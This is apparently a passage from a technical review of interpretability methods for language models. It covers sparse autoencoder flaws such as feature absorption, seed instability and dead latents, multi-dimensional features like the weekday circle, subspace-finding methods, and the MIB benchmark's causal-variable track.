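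Engels and colleagues tested better inference by replacing the encoder with an optimisation that picks the activations afresh for each input, but the unpredictable error fell only very slightly. Adding a linear prediction from the SAE outputs of earlier layers reduced it more. End-to-end training reserves latents for what affects the model's output. In one of Braun and colleagues' ordinary dictionaries, 593 latents represented the direction of highest variance, which had no functional effect after the first token, while the end-to-end dictionary used two latents for it.

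How much a dictionary leaves out also depends on the measure. Shi and colleagues collect several published figures and warn against converting between them.

| What was measured | Model | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| variance of the activations | Claude 3 Sonnet | at least 65% explained |
| the same, extrapolated to unlimited width | Gemma 2 9B | 18.6% unexplained |
| weighted paths from input to output | an 18-layer model with transcoders | 39% pass through error terms |
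| prompts for which researchers found the resulting explanation satisfying | Claude 3.5 Haiku | about a quarter |

Even figures with the same name may not be comparable. "Loss recovered" compares the model's loss with the SAE in place to its loss with the activation ablated, so it depends on the ablation method. Suppose an SAE raises the loss from 3.1 to 3.3. If setting the activation to zero gives a loss of 10, the SAE recovers (10 − 3.3)/(10 − 3.1), or 97%. If setting it to its mean gives a loss of 5, the same SAE recovers 89%.

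None of these figures measures how much of a particular behaviour depends on the error term. Measuring that requires a direct test on the task, such as removing the error terms from the circuit, as Marks and colleagues did.

### Why a general latent falls silent

Suppose the first coordinate of a two-dimensional state is 1 when a word begins with S, and the second is 1 when the word is "short". "Short" has the state (1, 1), and any other word beginning with S has (1, 0). Here are two dictionaries that rebuild both states perfectly.

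| Dictionary | Directions | Activations on another S word | Activations on "short" | L1 penalty on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one latent per feature | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 2λ |
| absorbing | (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 | 1, 0 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41λ |

The second dictionary has the lower loss for any positive λ. Penalising the number of active latents instead of their size also favours it, since that number falls from two to one. Its first latent appears to detect words beginning with S but does not activate on "short", because the more specific latent has absorbed that case. This is called feature absorption. A ReLU encoder can keep the first latent inactive on "short" by subtracting the second coordinate from the first. In feature splitting, the general latent disappears entirely as the dictionary widens. For example, separate latents for geometry and topology replace one for mathematics.

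Shi and colleagues report that David Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. One latent tracked words beginning with S well, with an F1 score of 0.81 out of 1, but did not respond to "short". A second latent, specific to that word, was active instead. When the researchers set this second latent to zero, the correct first letter's lead over the others fell by more than 6 logits, while every other latent changed it by less than 0.5. The effect vanished when they removed the "begins with S" direction from the second latent, so that latent represented the first letter as well as the word. Across many dictionaries, mean absorption rates reached about 0.35 and rose with width and sparsity. These rates depend on several hand-set thresholds and cover only spelling.

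Splitting need not reflect any finer structure in the model either. *Towards Principled Evaluations* generated data from two clusters and compared the best dictionary with two latents to a randomly constructed one with 1,000 latents. The larger dictionary had the lower combined loss over a wide range of penalties.

### The optimal dictionary cannot hold a hierarchy

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that both effects follow from the loss. He takes the loss of an SAE with an L1 penalty and uses the activations that minimise it, ignoring the limits of a real encoder. He then asks which dictionaries are local minima of that loss.

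For two latents, the condition is fairly simple. Let f̄₂ be the average activation of latent 2, and let θ be the angle between the two directions. On every input where latent 1 is off, compute

f₂/f̄₂ − 1.

If the dictionary is optimal, −cos θ lies between the smallest and the largest of these values.

For example, a latent for "labrador" might have an activation of 1 on 10% of inputs and 0 on the rest, so its average is 0.1. The formula then gives 9 when the latent is on and −1 when it is off. If "labrador" is sometimes on and sometimes off while latent 1 is off, the permitted range runs from −1 to 9 and every angle is allowed. But if latent 1 is "dog", "labrador" is always off when latent 1 is off, so the only value is −1. This requires cos θ = 1, so the two latents must have the same direction. Two distinct latents in this relation can always be improved on, so an optimal latent never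 fires only while another is active.

Splitting and absorption both avoid the conflict by making the latents mutually exclusive. If "dog" stays off for labradors, then "labrador" fires while "dog" is off, and the range is −1 to 9 again. A missing general latent is therefore not evidence that the model lacks the general concept, because the loss would have removed that latent even if the model had the concept.

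The loss also explains why splitting continues as dictionaries grow. A state that uses two latents with different directions could instead use one latent along their sum, which would lower the penalty. Dorrell finds that an extra latent can lower the loss whenever any state's error is longer than λ (with the penalty written as 2λ times the sum of activations). If many states lie along the same ray, however, one latent is enough for all of them.

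Dorrell tested whether a trained SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small comes close to this ideal. On text like its training data, he found no violations in any pair among 3,700 of its latents, or in the larger sets he sampled. He also found no pairwise violations on English Wikipedia, but he did find them on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. In one violation, a latent for French loan words in English text was active widely on French Wikipedia, including every time a certain grammatical latent was active. When he ran the SAE on states from other layers, violations increased with distance from layer 8.

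A dictionary trained on general web text may therefore be a poor fit for prompts from a specialised task, even if its average error looks acceptable. Dorrell suggests the condition as a quick check for poor fit. It is necessary but not sufficient, and he tested it only on pairs and samples of latents, so a dictionary that passes may still fit poorly.

A dictionary with too few latents merges correlated features into one, which is called hedging, so making the dictionary narrower does not cure splitting. The most promising remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, which requires the first few latents to rebuild the state on their own as well as together with the rest. In the example, if the latent for S has to rebuild "short" alone, the squared error is 2 when it doesn't fire and 1 when it does, so training favors firing. In a benchmark of over 200 dictionaries that Shi and colleagues discuss, widening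 from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents made absorption worse for every design except the Matryoshka SAE. However, the nesting imposes its own hierarchy, which the model may not use.

### Another seed, another dictionary

Ordinary dictionaries, like Braun and colleagues' end-to-end ones, can learn different latents when trained twice on the same data. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired each latent from one run with its best match in another. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the same match. Two runs on an MLP in Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 latents each, shared 42% of their latents. Runs with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of latents still occurred in only one.

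The proportion of latents shared between runs fell with dictionary size and rose with training length. An automated rater scored many of the unshared latents as interpretable, so each run missed some interpretable features that another run found.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 and measured how often single latents reappear across runs. They call a latent stable if a similar direction turns up in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one turns up in at most 5%. On average, a latent had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. This is well above the figures from Paulo and Belrose, but the study used dictionaries of only 16,384 latents and matched them by decoder direction alone.

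| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| top-k | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The L1 penalty gives the most reproducible latents but reconstructs the state less accurately. JumpReLU looks like the best compromise, with about a third as many unstable latents as top-k and almost the same accuracy. More data helps only up to a point, since about 8% of top-k latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

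Unstable latents matter less than would be expected from their number. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation or word fragments. Removing them harmed the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable latents.

Although few of the unstable latents match individually across seeds, together they occupy much the same region in every run. The principal directions of the unstable latents from one seed account well for those from another. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data by placing 20 of 100 known features in a shared plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 reliably, but latents in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A crowded plane can be divided into directions in many ways, and SAEs trained from different seeds divided it differently.

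This seems likely to explain some unstable latents in GPT-2, but the shared region has far more dimensions than a plane. Its effective rank, a count of dimensions that gives less weight to weak ones, is 59% to 65% of the stream's 768 dimensions. Knowing the region therefore narrows down an individual latent only slightly.

Gerasimov and colleagues reduced this instability by pooling latents from several runs, merging near-duplicates, keeping the 16,384 most likely to reappear, and training them briefly as a new SAE. The new SAE reconstructed states almost as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents, but the method requires training several dictionaries first. Barez and colleagues recommend that papers report stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, attribute the instability to training on one layer in isolation,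 and add a penalty to the objective that encourages features to evolve predictably from layer to layer. This made one summary of the dictionary more consistent between halves of the data, which is a weaker result than making individual latents reproducible.

### Rare features

Giving a latent to a feature that occurs on one token in a million barely lowers a loss averaged over tokens, so training may leave the feature out. Nobody has a full list of the features in a language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the features, trained SAEs with 3,200 latents, and counted a direction as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When some features were much more frequent than others, three of four SAE designs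 explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

The recovery rate depends heavily on the setting. Shi and colleagues note that it reached 43% for the best design, and that top-k recovered 99.9% of the directions when all features were equally frequent. The data also lacked the correlations and hierarchies of real text. Still, a dictionary can rebuild most of the variance and miss most of the features, so a low reconstruction error is poor evidence that a rare concept has its own latent.

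Common quality scores don't reliably reveal this problem. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real activations while freezing some of the weights at random values or keeping the directions close to their random start. These SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on a test of editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). In a stricter causal test, which used the task of identifying who receives a gift, a dictionary with random directions was much worse than a trained one at steering the model through a few latents, so training does find directions that matter for at least some behaviours.

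### Low-rank activations and dead latents

Some activations also fill only part of the space available to them. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured the effective rank of what each block writes to the residual stream. If σ_1, σ_2, … are the singular values of the centred activations, and p_k is σ_k divided by their sum, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k log p_k).

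Two equally strong directions have an effective rank of 2, while two with strengths 9 and 1 have an effective rank of 1.38. The effective rank of attention outputs was about 60% of the full dimension, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, recovering 99% of the model's loss took the top 39% of directions in the attention output and 97% in the residual stream. Each attention head writes to a small subspace and these subspaces overlap, so their combined output spans fewer dimensions than one might expect. The matrix that combines the heads compresses it further.

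Dictionaries for low-rank activations have many more dead latents. Wang and colleagues establish only a strong correlation and leave the cause open, but random initialization is a plausible one. The initial directions lie largely outside the subspace that the activations fill, and latents that point mostly outside it activate weakly and rarely rank among the k largest. Under a top-k rule, a latent that is never selected gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so it never turns towards the data.

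To fix this, they initialize the latents inside the active subspace. They take the leading singular vectors V of the activations, replace the random decoder directions W_dec with VVᵀW_dec, and set the encoder to the transpose of the result. With 32,768 latents on attention outputs, this nearly eliminated dead latents and reconstructed the activations slightly better than training with the auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues.

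With a million latents, a standard top-k SAE on the attention output of Llama 3.1 8B had 87% dead latents, leaving about 130,000 in use. Initialisation in the subspace still left many dead, more than the auxiliary loss did, although reconstruction was better. Combining this initialisation with SparseAdam, a version of the Adam optimiser that updates only the latents with a nonzero gradient, brought the share of dead latents below 1%.

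The gain is marginal for activations that already fill the space, as those in the residual stream usually do. It matters more for circuits that follow latents through attention outputs, such as those of Marks and colleagues. It may also matter for a dictionary trained only on the prompts of one task, because even the residual stream can have low rank on narrow data, as Wang and colleagues note.

### Consequences for the smallest set of latents

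Suppose a behaviour depends only on whether a word begins with S. In the two-coordinate example, the direction (1, 0) represents this feature, so a rank-1 subspace is enough. With the absorbing dictionary, the researcher needs both the general latent and the one for "short". If twenty words have absorbing latents, the researcher needs 21 latents for a feature that still has one dimension. (Curved features can also take up many latents, for a different reason.) A search on prompts that contain none of those twenty words would return only the general latent, which would appear sufficient but fail on "short".

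Absorption also harms selectivity. Setting the "short" latent to zero changes (1, 1) to (0, 0), which deletes the word's identity along with its first letter. Splitting can make a set look too small. In a very wide dictionary, a single latent may stand for the exact combination of features shared by a narrow set of prompts, and it would be useless on other prompts.

The error term also affects the count of latents, because a few latents may be sufficient only when it is included. Running the sufficiency test with and without the error term shows how much of the behaviour the latents account for on their own.

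The same search may return different latents, and a different number of them, on dictionaries trained with different seeds. A search with a high threshold should mostly pick stable latents, since those have larger effects, but behaviours that depend on a rare concept may be an exception. Repeating the search with several dictionaries and comparing the spans of the chosen directions is a better test than comparing lists of latents, because two sets with no latent in common can span nearly the same subspace.

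Some rare features have no latent in the dictionary, and some latents die during training, which leaves fewer candidates to search. The remaining options are to use broader latents, which bring in unrelated behaviour, or to leave the concept in the error term. In either case, the smallest set of latents in that dictionary may be larger than the behaviour requires, and a failed search is no evidence that the behaviour lacks a small subspace.

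## What if a feature needs more than one direction?

Every latent in an SAE has a single direction, but some features take up a plane or more. The best-studied example is the day of the week. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the seven days in calendar order around a circle. If we number the days from 0 to 6 and set the radius to 1, day a has the coordinates

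(cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7))

in some plane of the residual stream.

Two unrelated features with one direction each also span a plane, so Engels and colleagues define when a feature is truly two-dimensional. They call a feature reducible if it meets either of two conditions after some rotation and shift. The first is that its two coordinates are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be. The second is that it splits into parts that never occur together, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions. The coordinates of a day are not independent, because their squares always add up to 1. Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so the researchers score how close a feature comes to being reducible.

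### Why latents cover a circle in pieces

An SAE could rebuild the circle with four latents, one for each end of two perpendicular axes. Most days would need two active latents, and the activations for each day would add up to 1.27 on average. With seven latents, one pointing at each day, each day needs only one active latent, with an activation of 1. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower with seven latents than with four, although the feature has only two dimensions.

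Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call this tiling in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, such as a circle or a sphere.) Trained SAEs were less tidy than the example and mixed narrow latents with broad, redundant ones. Many different tilings fit the same curve equally well, which may be another reason dictionaries from different seeds differ.

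The latents for one circle often have directions similar enough to group them by. In the example, neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62. Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar directions, rebuilt the states from one group at a time, and looked at the principal components of the result. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2 small, they found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century. Bhalla and colleagues found that similar directions are not always enough to identify a group, so they also used how often latents are active together.

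To test whether the weekday circle affects the models' answers, Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". At the token for the day, they replaced the state's position in the plane with that of another day and set the rest of the state to its mean over the prompts. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as patching the whole state. The plane is therefore nearly sufficient to specify which day the prompt names. However, the mean supplies everything the prompts share, and Mistral answered only 31 of the 49 prompts correctly and Llama only 29.

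### Seven points or a ring?

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B adds days and months as ordinary numbers rather than by rotating around the circle. For "six months after August", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Distributed alignment search located the sum at the last token, just after layer 18, but no circle of months or days was detectable there until layers 22 to 25. Copying the relevant subspace from a run on "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". The weekday circle thus represents the input, while the addition uses other circular features, with periods such as 5 and 10 that suit decimal numbers.

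It is also doubtful whether the model uses the parts of the circle between the days. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves the state slightly towards Sunday, which suggested a continuous representation of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted the state by similar amounts. Moving the state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large step along a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

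Gupta and colleagues also moved the state around the circle at layer 2 and recorded the effect on later layers. The effect was small near each day and large in between, as expected from seven separate states. Uncertainty between two days moved the state towards the centre of the circle rather than along the arc between them. They caution that low sensitivity has not yet been proven to indicate a meaningful state, and that a concept with only seven values may be unusually discrete. If they are right, seven latents describe the days of the week better than they would describe a continuous quantity such as temperature. The latents still leave out the order of the days and the fact that the days share a plane.

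### Dividing the whole space by neighbour distance

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, look for subspaces directly, without a dictionary, a task or any labels. Their method, neighbour distance minimisation (NDM), divides the whole residual stream into perpendicular subspaces. An orthogonal matrix R rotates the states, and a partition divides the rotated coordinates into groups. If h_n^(s) denotes the coordinates of state n in group s, training adjusts R to minimise

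(1/N) Σ_s Σ_n min_{m≠n} ‖h_n^(s) − h_m^(s)‖

where N is the number of states. For every state and every subspace, this measures the distance to the nearest other state within that subspace.

To see why this separates independent variables, take a three-dimensional space with coordinates x, y and z. One variable has three possible values, each with its own direction in the xy-plane, and a second variable has its values along the z-axis. Each variable takes one value at a time, with varying strength. The states lie on three lines when projected onto the xy-plane, but spread over an area when projected onto the xz-plane, because that projection mixes both variables. The distance between nearest neighbours is roughly 1/N for N points on a line of length 1, and roughly 1/√N for N points filling a square with sides of length 1. With 10,000 states, neighbours are therefore about 100 times as far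 apart in the xz-plane as in the xy-plane, so the objective favours keeping x and y together.

Huang and Hahn give a second justification, which does not require each variable to take one value at a time. Neighbour distance roughly tracks entropy, a measure of how spread out the states are. The total correlation between the subspaces, which measures how much their contents depend on one another, is

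(sum of the subspaces' entropies) − (entropy of the whole state).

Rotation does not change the second term, so shrinking the first makes the subspaces more independent.

Gradient descent cannot set the sizes of the subspaces, so NDM starts with many small ones of equal size. During training, it regularly estimates the mutual information between pairs of subspaces, which measures how much can be inferred about one from the other. If a pair's mutual information exceeds a threshold, NDM merges the two subspaces and continues training.

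Huang and Hahn first tested NDM on a small network that stores 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features came in two groups of 20, with at most one feature active per group. NDM divided the space into two six-dimensional subspaces, each containing one group and almost nothing from the other.

GPT-2 small has no such answer key, but earlier work had mapped some of its circuits. Huang and Hahn used two of them, one that works out who receives a gift and one that chooses a plausible end year for an event. They changed one piece of information, such as the previous token or the position of a name, then patched each subspace separately. If a single subspace carries that information, it should account for most of the effect. They measured how concentrated the effect was with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. With ten subspaces, it is 0 if all have the same effect and 0.9 if one has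 the entire effect.

| Method | Patching effect | Effect per dimension | Average of all measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| random rotation | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| groups of similar SAE latents | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| NDM | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The figures are averages over five tests, and the last column includes a third measure that divides by the variance in each subspace. Without correction for size, the SAE groups do about as well as NDM, but their effect is concentrated in the larger subspaces. NDM has the advantage of also concentrating information in smaller ones. However, Huang and Hahn chose NDM's settings using these same tests, so its scores may be somewhat inflated.

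The method also found meaningful subspaces in larger models. One experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose residual stream has 1,536 dimensions, with prompts that first claim Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and then ask for his field. Patching one 256-dimensional subspace affected the model's use of what it had learned in training, with little effect on its use of the prompt, while patching another subspace of 64 dimensions mainly affected its use of the prompt.

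These subspaces are much larger than the plane of the weekday circle. Huang and Hahn acknowledge that their partition is coarse, since the merging starts from subspaces of at least 32 dimensions. A variable with only a few values, such as sentiment, may need far fewer dimensions. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, which allows at most 24 subspaces of this size, so each probably has to carry several variables.

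### Blocks instead of single directions

Block-sparse featurizers keep the large dictionary of an SAE but replace its single directions with small blocks of directions. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, write the state as

x ≈ Σ z_g D_g

where the sum runs over the few active blocks, D_g contains the b directions of block g, and z_g contains b coordinates, which may be negative. A block with b = 2 is enough for the weekday circle. The length of z_g measures how strongly a weekday is present, and its angle gives the day.

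In the two simplest versions, the encoder computes coordinates for every block and keeps the k blocks with the largest norm ‖z_g‖. Suppose one block has coordinates (0.6, −0.8), with norm 1, and another has (0.9, 0), with norm 0.9. With k = 1, the encoder keeps the first block, even though the second contains the largest coordinate. Rotating the directions within a block changes its coordinates but not its norm, so the selection depends on the subspace and not on the basis. An active block counts once toward k however many of its coordinates are nonzero, which removes the incentive for tiling that comes from penalising each direction.

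Blocks also take fewer bits to describe. Listing which 16 of 4,096 blocks are active takes about 148 bits. If each block has four directions, an ordinary SAE of the same size has 16,384 latents, and listing 64 active ones takes about 600 bits. However, larger blocks require more coordinates, so they don't always shorten the overall description. In the vision model DINOv3, Fel and colleagues found that blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest one. When they allowed 16 dimensions per block, the average block used only about three.

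They also revisited InceptionV1, an older image classifier with neurons that detect curves. Each neuron responds to a narrow range of orientations, and so does each SAE latent. A single block covered all 360 degrees, which suggests the separate detectors are parts of one feature.

### Blocks can still split a feature

In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) tested the method on artificial data, where the true features are known. They placed 128 features in 128 dimensions, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes such as circles and helices, and made each state by adding four features together. The featurizer had 256 blocks of three dimensions and kept four blocks at a time. For each feature, they picked the block whose activity best matched it and measured R², the share of the feature's variance that the block recovered.

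| Method | Mean R², independent features | Mean R², correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE of matched size, raw latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| same SAE, latents grouped after training | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Raw latents are a weak baseline here because one direction cannot recover a circle. Blocks outperform the better of two grouping methods by 0.12 for independent features and 0.18 for correlated ones. Grouping relies on which latents are active together, so it can merge separate features that tend to occur together.

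Some features were split between two blocks, although each could fit in one. Which features split varied across ten random seeds, and every feature had a single block in at least one seed. Changing the number of blocks did not prevent the splitting, even when it matched the number of features. The two blocks typically covered nearly perpendicular parts of the same shape. Early in training, both moved towards the feature's strongest directions, then drifted apart. Jerpelea and Ananthram suspect that each block learns mainly from the states on which it is active, which reinforces small differences, but they say they do not fully understand the process.

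They reduced the splitting with a selection rule called Tournament Top-K. The rule goes through the blocks from the largest norm down and skips any block that overlaps too much with one already chosen. Two blocks that share a feature can then no longer be active together, so each has to learn to rebuild the whole feature by itself. This makes them more alike, and once their overlap passes a second threshold, the block that has won more often keeps the feature permanently. On the correlated data, the share of well-recovered manifolds rose from 0.77 to 0.90. (The first figure is a share of shapes and only happens to equal the mean R² in the table.)

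Mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions failed. Larger blocks tend to have larger norms, so they were selected most of the time, while correcting for size favoured the smallest blocks too much. When every block had three dimensions, a single block sometimes captured up to three separate one-dimensional features. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes a similar architecture with a penalty that lowers the rank of each block, which might let blocks of the same nominal size adapt to different features.

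Most of the evidence for block-sparse featurizers comes from vision. Jerpelea and Ananthram also trained them on DINOv3 and CLIP, where most features split across several blocks. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) extends them to models that combine images, language and robot actions, and reports features for language as well as perception. But typical sizes may differ in text, since Fel and colleagues suggest that the average of three dimensions in vision may reflect the spatial nature of visual tasks.

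### Regions with their own directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, applied a different method to language models, the mixture of factor analysers (MFA). It divides activation space into regions and gives each region its own small set of directions. A state in region k has the form

x = μ_k + W_k z + ε

where μ_k is the centroid, or average state, of the region, the columns of W_k are its local directions, z contains the coordinates along them, and ε is noise. Both z and ε follow normal distributions, so each region is a cloud that extends mainly along its local directions. As with blocks, only the subspace spanned by W_k is meaningful, because one can rotate its columns without changing the shape of the cloud.

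Training starts from centroids found by K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then adjusts the centroids, directions and noise together to maximize the probability of the observed states. For a new state, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it belongs to each region, and the model rebuilds the state as an average over regions, weighted by these probabilities. Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures on 100 million states from each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with up to 32,000 regions and ten local directions per region.

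Some regions were broad, such as one about films, whose local directions separated genres. Others were narrow, such as one for the word "National", whose local directions separated the word's different contexts. With more regions, Gemma's were mostly narrow, while Llama's stayed mostly broad even at 32,000 regions.

The centroids therefore show only part of what a state contains. Suppose states from film reviews cluster around (10, 0) and states from sports reports around (−10, 0). In both, the second coordinate is +1 for the past tense and −1 for the present. A mixture with two regions would have its centroids at (10, 0) and (−10, 0), which differ in topic but not in tense. Tense would appear only as local variation, so swapping the centroids would change the topic and leave the tense alone. With four regions, the centroids could separate the tenses as well. Whether a variable appears in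 the centroids or in the local variation thus depends on the number of regions and on how far the variable moves the state compared with everything else. The direction for tense might also differ between regions, and a search for one direction across all text would then miss it.

Fel and colleagues criticise the mixture for treating features as alternatives when several may be present together. Suppose one region covers the x-axis and another the y-axis, with both centroids at zero. If both features are present, the state might be (1, 1). The best approximation is (1, 0) in the first region and (0, 1) in the second, and no weighted average of these equals (1, 1). On artificial sums of features, the mixture reached an R² of 0.38, compared with 0.93 to 0.97 for block-sparse featurizers. Adding the regions' contributions instead of averaging them raised its R² to 0.88. But Fel and colleagues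 generated these data from the same additive model that their method assumes. If states in language models form clusters, the mixture may fit them better than it fit these data.

### Size, number and overlap

The three methods make different assumptions about the subspaces they look for.

| | NDM | Block-sparse featurizer | Mixture of factor analysers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of each subspace | set by merging, at least 32 dimensions so far | fixed in advance, often 3 | fixed in advance, 10 in the language-model study |
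| Number of subspaces | limited by the width of the stream | can exceed what fits side by side | one per region, up to 32,000 |
| Overlap | none, all perpendicular | allowed | allowed |
| What makes up a state | a part in every subspace | a sum over a few active blocks | usually one region's centroid and local variation |

NDM's subspaces are the easiest to test for sufficiency and necessity, because they are the same for every input and projecting one out leaves the others unchanged. This requires the model to store different variables in perpendicular subspaces, and only a limited number of these fit in the residual stream. Block-sparse featurizers allow superposition between blocks, so projecting out one block's subspace can damage others, as it can with SAE latents. In a mixture, the local subspace changes with the region, so a researcher who wants one subspace for a variable has to combine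 directions from every region where the variable matters.

NDM would place the plane of the weekday circle inside a subspace of at least 32 dimensions that also holds other information. A block-sparse featurizer could give the plane its own block, with one dimension left over if b = 3. A mixture with many regions might well give each day its own region, so the circle would appear only in the arrangement of the seven centroids.

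## Which method isolates a known variable best?

Most studies of these methods chose their own tasks, models and measures, so their scores are hard to compare. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB, 2025) tests several methods on the same ones. In its causal-variable track, researchers first name a variable that the model may use, such as the carried 1 in addition. They then use each method to search for the part of the model's state that encodes it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the track's rules and reports scores for the original methods and two newer ones.

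### Pairs, variables and scores

For MIB, a method must supply a featurizer, which is an invertible function that rewrites the state in new coordinates, and a list of which new coordinates encode the variable. In distributed alignment search (DAS), the featurizer is a rotation. MIB then runs an interchange intervention on the listed coordinates and scores the method by its interchange intervention accuracy over all the prompt pairs.

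In one addition pair, the base prompt is 17 + 25 and the counterfactual is 30 + 47. The base's ones digits add up to 12, so its carry is 1, while the counterfactual's add up to 7, so its carry is 0. Setting the base's carry to 0 should turn 42 into 32, which is not the right answer to either problem. If the swap copies something else, the algorithm predicts a different number.

| What the swap copies | Predicted output |
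|---|---|
| nothing relevant | 42 |
| only the carry | 32 |
| only the ones digit of the sum | 47 |
| the carry and the ones digit | 37 |
| everything | 77 |

Only an output of 32 counts as a success, even though the other outputs would show whether a method copied too little or too much.

The multiple-choice task (MCQA) has two variables. Each prompt states a fact, such as the colour of a box, then asks about it and lists four labelled options. The order variable is the position of the right option in the list, and the answer variable is the label the model prints. Suppose the right option is fourth in the base prompt, labelled D, and first in the counterfactual, labelled Q. Copying the order variable from the counterfactual into the base should make the model print A, the base's first label, while copying the answer variable should make it print Q. These variables resemble the pointer and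 payload that Prakash and colleagues found in stories about belief.

MIB also includes school science questions (ARC), a task of identifying who receives a gift, and facts about cities (RAVEL). It tests a model on a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right. It tests every method on the same pairs and scores leaderboard entries on a private test set. There are 110 training examples for MCQA, 34,400 for addition and 100,000 for RAVEL.

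### The ranking depends on the layer

MIB compares DAS with masks over three sets of directions: the raw coordinates, the principal components and SAE latents. The scores below are for the answer variable on the easier ARC questions in Gemma-2 2B.

| Method | Mean over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88 | 94 |
| mask over raw coordinates | 82 | 99 |
| mask over principal components | 78 | 98 |
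| mask over SAE latents | 70 | 89 |

DAS has the highest mean but only the third-highest score at a single layer. Arad and colleagues' results on the other tasks help explain this because they include whole-state patching as a baseline. The next table shows the mean over layers, with the best layer's score in brackets.

| Method | MCQA answer, Gemma-2 | MCQA order, Gemma-2 | Carry, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama-3.1 |
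|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 95 (97) | 77 (93) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| mask over raw coordinates | 84 (99) | 63 (84) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| mask over principal components | 57 (96) | 52 (81) | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
| mask over SAE latents | 73 (90) | 51 (65) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
| whole-state patching | 61 (100) | 44 (77) | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |

For the MCQA answer, whole-state patching succeeds every time at its best layer. At that layer, the state presumably contains nothing else that both differs between the prompts and affects the output, so there is nothing to isolate the answer from. A mask can match whole-state patching there by selecting nearly all components, while DAS swaps a subspace of limited rank and may miss some of the relevant information.

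At most layers, however, the state contains both the answer and information from the base prompt that the model still needs, so copying too much spoils the output. DAS probably does best on average because it can pick out directions at any angle, while a mask can only select from a fixed set.

Neither number is ideal for comparing methods. The mean includes layers where the variable may not be present at the chosen token, so no method could succeed there. A method can get a high best-layer score by copying everything, and picking the highest of many layers also favours lucky results. On MCQA, where each test set has 50 questions, one question can change the score by two points.

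The order variable is a better test because whole-state patching doesn't solve it in Gemma-2 at any layer. DAS scores 93 in Gemma-2 and 91 in Llama-3.1 8B, while whole-state patching scores 77 and 68, respectively. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B, however, whole-state patching already scores 99, so DAS's perfect score there is not evidence of isolation.

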